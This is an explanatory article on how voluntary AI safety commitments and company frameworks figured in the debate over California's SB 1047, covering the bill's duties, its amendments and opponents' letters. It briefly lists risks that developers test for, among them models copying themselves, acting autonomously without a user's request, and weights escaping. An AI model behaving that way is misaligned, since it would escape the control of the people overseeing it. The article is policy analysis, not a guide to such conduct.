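# Voluntary AI safety frameworks in the fight over California's SB 1047 and its 2024 veto

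## What had AI developers promised before California took up SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have required the developers of those models to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. By the time of the veto, the leading developers had made public promises about safety, some to governments and some in their own policies. Some of the bill's opponents cited those promises as a reason not to legislate, while some supporters cited them as a reason to pass it. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which made it a legal duty to publish and follow the kind of safety policy that several companies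 had already adopted voluntarily.

The promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train such a model on vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can often undo its safety training, so theft of the weights is a recurring worry. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so both California bills set a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million.

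### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of their eight promises. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models before major public releases, which means having people attack a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. They agreed to look in particular at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems and whether a model could copy itself. They also promised to restrict access to unreleased model weights to staff who needed it and to run programmes for detecting insider threats. For each significant new release, they promised to publish an account of the safety evaluations, the model's limitations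 and the results of adversarial testing. The remaining promises covered information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, marking of AI-generated images and audio, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where these promises mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the bar. A company that released a model no stronger than GPT-4 therefore had not promised to red-team it or report on it. No company promised to withhold a model, whatever the test results.

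Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this second round, applied each company's promises to models more powerful than its own best one. This was a sensible change from the July wording, which would have required almost nothing of most of the eight because they were not competing at the frontier.

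Nobody could enforce these commitments directly. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described them as non-binding, and O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the companies had not settled who would audit them or hold them accountable. The nearest thing to a legal remedy was the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against companies that deceive consumers, since a broken public promise can count as deception. But the Commission can use that power only after a company has broken its promise, and it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is not easy with a pledge about insider threats.

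The seven companies also agreed to keep these promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. However, it had federal legislation in mind and did not mention the states, which left room to argue that a California statute was not the law meant to replace the commitments.

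### How a company framework works

A company safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first framework to appear, took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level set out the precautions needed for models with certain capabilities. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

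A model can reach ASL-3, for example, if access to it would substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what the same person could do with search engines and textbooks. By a catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it began with biological weapons. The threshold depends on what the model knows, even if it is trained to refuse harmful requests, because Anthropic reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

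Crossing the threshold triggered two sets of safeguards. Before training a model at ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal them and even a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone could use the model, including Anthropic's own staff, leading experts had to spend many dozens of hours per subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it without succeeding. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

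Because no one can test a model continuously while it trains, Anthropic's policy included a margin for error. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times more "effective compute" to become dangerous. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the same result would have taken without any improvement in training methods.) Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model that passed the warning point just after one test would therefore still need at least about 1.5 times more effective compute at the next test to become dangerous. This margin depends on knowing how much compute lies between a test result and a dangerous capability, but Anthropic conceded in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

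If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would stop and investigate. A model close to the danger level would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. But Anthropic could also conclude that its test had been too cautious, write a new one, and resume. That was reasonable given how crude the tests were, though it was also the obvious point for a company to give in to commercial pressure.

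Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The company also had to publish the change before acting on it. A designated officer reported to the board and the trust each quarter. The policy gave nobody outside the company the power to enforce it. Anthropic has since rewritten it several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.1.

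OpenAI followed with a similar plan, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff would grade each one low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it. For example, a model that could help anyone with an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon would rate high, but OpenAI could still release it if safeguards lowered the grade to medium. The company described its estimates of the levels as speculative. A new Safety Advisory Group was to advise OpenAI's leadership and board, so oversight again stayed within the company.

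Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), on 17 May 2024, when SB 1047 was already before the legislature. It defined "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company's language was softer than Anthropic's. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully implemented by early 2025. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, complained that its drafters often wrote "aim" but never "commit", and that they had not tied particular safeguards to particular test results. Both complaints are fair. Google DeepMind listed matching safeguards to capability levels as future work. It said it would pause development or deployment if safeguards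 were not ready, but it also allowed itself to use "additional protocols" instead, such as more precise tests.

METR compared these three policies when it first surveyed the field in August 2024, the month SB 1047 passed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve. During the fight over the bill, people could therefore appeal to only a handful of company frameworks, all less than a year old.

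### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Other companies had promised to write frameworks of this kind. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all seven of the first White House signatories, as well as Cohere and IBM from the second round. The newcomers were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

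The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further than the White House commitments. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what it would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition changes as the technology advances, while the California bills used a fixed numerical cutoff.

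The pledges still had no outside enforcer and, as Rama (2024) noted in the trade press, no legal weight. The companies chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and could revise their approach as long as they explained the change publicly. Publication at least gave outsiders a standard to measure a company against. Among the supporters whom the British government quoted, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said that regulation would obviously have to accompany the pledges, and Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought that they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Hendrycks also ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so he at least saw no conflict between voluntary pledges and legislation.

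### Federal orders, guidance and testing agreements

Only one federal measure of the period put a legal duty on frontier developers. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. The order made companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold SB 1047 also used. They had to disclose their training plans, their measures to protect the weights and the results of their red-team tests, and the Commerce Department could enforce this with the Act's penalties. But the order required only disclosure, so a company whose tests went badly could still release the model after reporting the results. Presidents can also revoke executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office.

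The order also led to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In July 2024 the Institute published draft guidance for public comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It recommended that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, guard against theft, measure the danger before release and keep watch afterwards. The company frameworks already contained similar measures. The guidance was voluntary, and NIST is not a regulator and had no power to inspect or fine developers.

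On 29 August 2024, as California's legislature was taking its final votes on SB 1047, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) covered the agreements alongside the push for the California bill. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the Institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on testing them, and suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST mentioned no power to delay a release. Still, for the first time, a federal body could examine these companies' unreleased models itself, as long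 as the companies allowed it.

### Timeline, July 2023 to September 2025

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
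- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- July 2024: The AI Safety Institute publishes its draft guidance on misuse.
- Late August 2024: The legislature passes SB 1047, and the Institute announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the executive order.
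- February 2025: The summit in France opens, the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.

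## What would SB 1047 have made compulsory?

In ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Senator Wiener calls SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" to write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made. That is a fair description of some of the bill's requirements, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but others went well beyond anything the companies had promised a government. Legislators amended the bill ten times between February and August 2024, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, so descriptions of spring drafts can be wrong about the final text. The version Newsom received was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses had passed at the end of August.

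### Covered models and critical harms

Until 2027, the bill's "covered models" would have been those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves from average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, could also have created a covered model if it started from one, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the numbers of operations but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. A start-up with a cheap model would therefore have stayed outside the bill whatever the agency decided. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for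 legislators, no models this advanced were known to exist in June 2024.

The bill would also have given developers duties concerning copies and altered versions of their models, which it called derivatives. Derivatives matter most when a developer releases its weights for anyone to download and retrain. The final definition included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safety training someone had stripped out for a few thousand dollars. The June version had no such cost condition, so this was probably a drafting error. The developer might still have been responsible, because the original model could have "materially enabled" the harm.

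Most of the safety duties turned on the risk of a "critical harm", which could be any of the following:

- The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
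- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure refers to damage, not a fine. The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the last item is open-ended, so courts would have had to decide what counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and Anthropic had made a similar exclusion for ASL-3. The bill also excluded harm done with other software to which the model had made no material contribution.

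### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. In a shutdown, it would have had to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure.

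The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol, the bill's counterpart to a company framework, before training. The protocol had to set out the developer's protections, its tests for critical harm, the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol. The tests had to account for what other people might do to the model after training. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to readily see whether the developer had met them. Google DeepMind's first framework would probably have failed that standard, because it left the matching of safeguards to capability levels as future work. A senior member of staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish it. The published version could omit trade secrets, confidential information and details that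 might endanger the public, but the Attorney General could ask for the full text.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model. This ban went further than the White House commitments, which tied testing to public releases, because it covered a company's own use of its model.

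From 1 January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor would have had unredacted access to check the developer's compliance and assess its internal controls, and the developer would then have had to publish a redacted audit report. Each year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, including an estimate of the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not be enough even if everyone followed it.

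Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had happened. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted without a user's request, its weights were stolen or escaped, the developer's controls failed critically, or someone used the model without authorisation to cause critical harm.

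The bill would also have barred developers from retaliating against employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or from using employment contracts to silence them. These protections would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and applied to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

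When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company renting it out would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for, and to assess whether it intended to train such a model. The company would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. These rules would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which could reach the 10^26-operation threshold for covered models in about twelve days at full theoretical speed.

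SB 1047 would have required developers and cloud providers to "consider" industry best practice and voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and NIST, but not to follow either.

### How the state could have enforced it

The final standard was reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law. A court asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done, and it can find that a developer took reasonable care even though harm occurred. The bill listed considerations that were relevant but not conclusive, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how thoroughly it investigated the risks, and whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. Company frameworks would therefore have become evidence in court. Anthropic's policy could have been used as evidence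 against a developer with a weaker one, and matching the rest of the industry would not automatically have protected a developer.

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. Injured people would have relied on existing law, which the bill left in place. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, noted that California's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, so liability for careless developers was not wholly new. The bill would have spelled out what care required and let the state act on a breach without waiting for a victim to sue.

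The large civil penalties applied only to violations in 2026 or later that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. For the cheapest covered model, trained with just over $100 million of computing, this came to about $10 million and then $30 million. That first penalty would have been only about 2 percent of the smallest amount of damage that counted as critical. Developers faced greater exposure from damages, including punitive damages, which the Attorney General could also seek and the bill did not cap. Cloud providers and auditors faced smaller penalties, starting at $50,000 and limited to $10 million for related violations.

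Under SB 1047 as passed, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurred. Any violation would have been enough, such as a missing protocol or a skipped audit. But the state could not have collected the percentage-based penalties unless there had been harm or an imminent threat.

### From the March version to the final text

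The bill had started out stricter in some ways. Under the March version, developers would have had to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities and, if they could, certify this under penalty of perjury. Those who couldn't would have had to meet a longer list of duties, and could not have started training while an unreasonable risk remained. This version had no $100 million floor. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have reviewed the certificates, issued standards and set up a system for accrediting outside assessors.

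By June the bill included the cost floor, and the Assembly committee had moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers still had to file a certificate with the division each year. Their protocols had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developers would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Wiener substantially amended the bill in August in response to industry advice, including Anthropic's. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill on 15 August, and the changes entered the text on 19 August. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury (Bustamante 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The final text kept the Board of Frontier Models, with nine members, to approve regulations and guidance from the Government Operations Agency.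 But filings would now go to the Attorney General, and no specialist office would have the job of reading them, which was a loss because a weak protocol is hard to spot without technical staff.

The new wording also required developers to take reasonable care instead of providing reasonable assurance. If a company ran the best tests available, found nothing and released a model that later helped someone build a weapon, it may well have taken reasonable care, but a court could more easily find that its tests had never justified an assurance. Developers had good reason to prefer the new wording, because in 2024 no one could prove much about a model's upper limits.

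Other changes between June and August made the bill stricter by moving the start of audits from 2028 to 2026 and requiring developers to publish their protocols instead of only giving them to the state. The penalties shrank because they were now a percentage of a narrower set of costs, whereas the June version had counted the whole cost of developing a model apart from labour. According to the committee's summary, the June version allowed injunctions and damages only after harm or an imminent threat, but put no such limit on penalties. The final text applied that limit to penalties and removed it from injunctions.

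The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Press reports disagree about the August votes, but the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 28 August lists 48 members in favour and 16 against. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to FastDemocracy, which cites the page in the Senate's journal. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

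### What was already promised and what was new

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill was not onerous, partly because its risk assessments matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". The table compares the duties in the final bill with the promises in force or pending by August 2024.

| Duty in the final bill | Voluntary promises | What the bill would have added |
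|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic capabilities before release | Already promised in the White House commitments and the company frameworks | Tests before a company's own use too, and records that others could use to repeat them |
| Protect the weights | Already promised in the White House commitments | A legal duty that extended to sophisticated attackers |
| Write and publish a safety plan | Already promised by the 16 Seoul companies, for early 2025 | A plan in place before training, with rules that outsiders could check |
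| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Promised in part, with thresholds that each company chose | One legal test, unreasonable risk, for every developer |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Promised in part, as pauses in development | The ability to stop training and every copy under the developer's control |
| Report safety incidents | Promised in part, as general information sharing | A 72-hour deadline and reports to the Attorney General |
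| Hire an independent auditor every year | New; not in the White House or Seoul commitments | A check on compliance, with a published report |
| Sign a yearly statement of compliance | New | A named executive who answers for it to the state |
| Protect whistleblowers | New; not in the White House or Seoul commitments | Legal protection, including for warnings about lawful conduct |
| Check cloud customers | New | Identity checks, records and a shutdown capability |
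| Face lawsuits and penalties | New | Injunctions, damages and penalties based on computing cost |

Most of what SB 1047 would have required developers to do to their models was already in some voluntary promise, at least in part. The bill's larger additions concerned enforcement. No outside body enforced the voluntary promises, whereas under SB 1047 an auditor would have looked for lapses and the Attorney General could have sued the company. Even the U.S. AI Safety Institute's role under its August 2024 agreements was to test models, not to check whether companies kept their own rules.

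Some current and former employees of frontier AI companies also wanted outside checks. The committee opened its analysis with their letter, in which they wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks relied on such structures. The bill would also have applied to companies with no framework, since its duties depended on a model's size and cost, not on what its developer had signed.

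## Which opponents cited voluntary commitments, and what did they argue from them?

Only five of thirteen letters and alerts opposing SB 1047 in 2024 mention voluntary commitments. OpenAI wrote one of the five, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote the other four. The remaining eight, from investors, trade groups, think tanks and members of Congress, relied on other arguments, such as harm to start-ups or the immaturity of safety testing. None of the thirteen cites a company safety framework as a reason to reject the bill, and OpenAI did not mention its own, which it had published eight months earlier.

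### OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that states would dilute it by competing with them for scarce specialists. He listed the White House commitments of July 2023 as part of a federal effort already under way, alongside Biden's executive order and the international declarations of Bletchley, the G7 and Seoul. He did not mention that OpenAI had promised in Seoul three months earlier to publish a safety framework.

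Kwon returned to the commitments later in the letter and misdescribed them. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, and that the order included voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and this one came three months after the commitments and imposed a legal duty to report. Merging the two made the promises look firmer than they were. Kwon also wrote that these provisions had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests they had changed little at OpenAI.

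The California Chamber's coalition had been citing voluntary commitments since the spring, though at first for a different purpose. On 26 March, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, joined the Chamber and six other groups in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, objecting that the bill went further than any existing voluntary commitments, federal guidance or foreign laws. On 8 May the coalition, now ten groups including SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, repeated the objection to the Senate Appropriations Committee. This treats voluntary commitments as a measure of how much regulation is reasonable. It is a weak argument, because companies had chosen the commitments themselves and a law that required no more would have added only enforcement.

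The coalition made a better objection in the same letters. The spring versions of the bill required developers to assess a model's hazardous capabilities before training it, and the coalition pointed out that a developer cannot test a model it has not trained. Legislators removed the requirement in June.

By August the coalition was using the commitments to show that its members already took safety seriously. In a *Floor Alert* sent to legislators on 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that the country needed a national approach and that many of its members had signed the White House commitments for this reason. It insisted that the federal government "IS acting", citing as an example the draft guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had published in July.

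After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September. They again cited their members' support for the White House commitments and for Newsom's own executive order on AI. They also suggested that California could do "something similar" through an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on the Institute's new standards, which were still the draft guidance. The coalition thus used voluntary commitments to argue for delay and a different bill, not as a permanent substitute for state law.

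### Opponents who argued on other grounds

SIIA did not sign the September letter. It had already written to Newsom on 30 August with the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents electronics and technology companies (SIIA and CTA, 2024). NIST had announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the day before. The two groups did not mention the White House commitments, but they made a similar argument, that leading AI firms were already working with the AI Safety Institute. Their main complaint was that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risks of frontier models when there were none. They also thought the bill would drive users towards less safe foreign models.

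The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts, which it did not name (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 22 August 2024). Most of the letter concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the small businesses that use them.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August. Its letter closely follows the Chamber coalition's spring letters in several passages but omits their comparison with voluntary commitments. NVCA relied on the executive order, NIST's work and the danger to start-ups, which it said had raised $159 billion in California since 2020. It also quoted the bill's rules on "hazardous capability", which legislators had dropped two months earlier. NVCA later signed the coalition's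 veto request, which did cite the commitments, and NVCA (2024) sent Newsom its own request on 12 September.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed legal case against the bill. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August. He did not mention voluntary commitments, and the firm had made none. He argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal criminal law already prohibits weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. He also argued that it would create new civil liability, expose company officers to perjury charges over uncertain estimates, and favour closed models over open ones.

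Some of Ramaswamy's claims about start-ups were wrong. He wrote that three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but he was counting the original training runs of models such as Llama 3.1, and that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. He also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Under the June text, a "developer" was someone who trained a covered model or used a very large amount of computing power to fine-tune one, so a start-up making small changes would not have qualified. His concern about perjury was more reasonable, since any sensible officer would have been nervous about swearing to an estimate of how likely a protocol was to fail. Legislators removed the perjury penalty two weeks later.

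He also raised two constitutional objections. The first relied on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade between states and lets courts strike down a law whose burdens clearly exceed its local benefits. He cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's pork rules, in which a majority of the justices endorsed that test, though the pork producers challenging the rules lost. The second was that the bill required no connection to California, and that developers could escape it by leaving the state because state laws normally stop at the border. These objections weaken each other, because a law that developers can avoid by moving burdens the rest of the country less.

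Other groups focused on start-ups and open source. Engine (2024), a non-profit that lobbies for start-ups, argued on 6 August that the state should regulate harmful uses and not model development. A group of free-market and technology think tanks, including the International Center for Law & Economics, had written to the legislature in June, on the 14th according to ALEC Action (2024), another signatory. They objected to the bill's cost threshold because computing gets cheaper. One company could train a model for just over $100 million and fall under the law, while a competitor could train an equivalent model for less six months later and escape it. That is a fair criticism of a fixed dollar figure, though falling costs would also have exempted later start-ups, the companies that opponents most wanted to protect.

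Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote jointly on 8 August about the bill's effects on open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024). On 28 August, eight groups urged Newsom to veto the bill in a joint letter (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). They called its critical harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted laws aimed at people who misuse AI (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024).

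Google, Meta and Y Combinator all wrote against the bill in June. Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, argued that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Google also claimed that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and added that industry and governments were working together on benchmarks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

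Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised an open letter on open-source AI and competition (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024). More than 130 founders signed it, warning that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener disputed this, and the bill contained no such penalty. The criminal risk came from the perjury clause, which would have punished lying to the state about a model. Even Ramaswamy, who disliked that clause, accepted that perjury requires willful conduct.

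Opposition from Democrats in Congress was more awkward for Wiener, a Democrat himself. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on 7 August. She argued that the tests and standards needed to implement the bill were badly underdeveloped, and that it neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (Lofgren 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, sent Newsom their concerns. OpenAI's letter says that they urged a veto if the Assembly passed the bill unchanged. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, welcoming the latest amendments but still opposing the bill and asking the state to defer to Congress (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). Neither Lofgren's own letter nor the one with Eshoo mentions the companies' commitments.

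The table covers only the letters found, so it is not a complete list of opponents. "Not established" is not a claim either way.

| Date in 2024 | Author | Document | Cites voluntary commitments? | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California Chamber coalition, with CCIA | Letter to Senate Judiciary Committee | Yes, as a yardstick | Vague, unworkable standards; a federal matter |
| 8 May | California Chamber coalition, with SIIA | Letter to Senate Appropriations Committee | Yes, as a yardstick | The same; let NIST finish first |
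| June | Google | Letter to Assembly members and Newsom's administration | Not established | Harm to innovation |
| June | Meta | Letter to Wiener | Not established | No standards or benchmarks; open source |
| June | Y Combinator and founders | Open letter | Not established | Open source and competition |
| 14 June | Think tanks, with the International Center for Law & Economics | Letter to Wiener and the legislature | No | Impossible guarantees; open source |
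| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Letter to Wiener | No | Start-ups, liability, the Constitution, existing criminal law |
| 6 August | NVCA | Letter to Assembly Appropriations Committee | No | Start-ups; conflict with federal rules |
| 6 August | Engine | Letter to Wiener | No | Start-ups; regulate uses instead |
| 7 August | Lofgren | Letter to Wiener | No | Safety science too young |
| 8 August | Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Letter to Wiener, the Assembly and Newsom | Not established | Open source |
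| 15 August | Eight members of Congress | Letter to Newsom | Not established | Safety science unsolved |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Letter to Speaker Rivas | No | Safety science unsolved; defer to Congress |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Letter to Wiener | Yes, twice | Frontier AI is a federal matter |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Letter to Newsom | No | Premature; duplicates federal efforts |
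| 23 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Floor alert to legislators | Yes | National approach; liability |
| 28 August | Eight groups, with NetChoice | Joint letter to Newsom | Not established | Theoretical harms; punish misuse instead |
| 30 August | SIIA and CTA | Veto request | No, but cites work with the AI Safety Institute | No way yet to measure the risks |
| 6 September | California Chamber of Commerce and 13 other groups | Veto request | Yes | Liability; federal action; wait a year |
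| 12 September | NVCA | Veto request | Not established | Written on behalf of venture investors |

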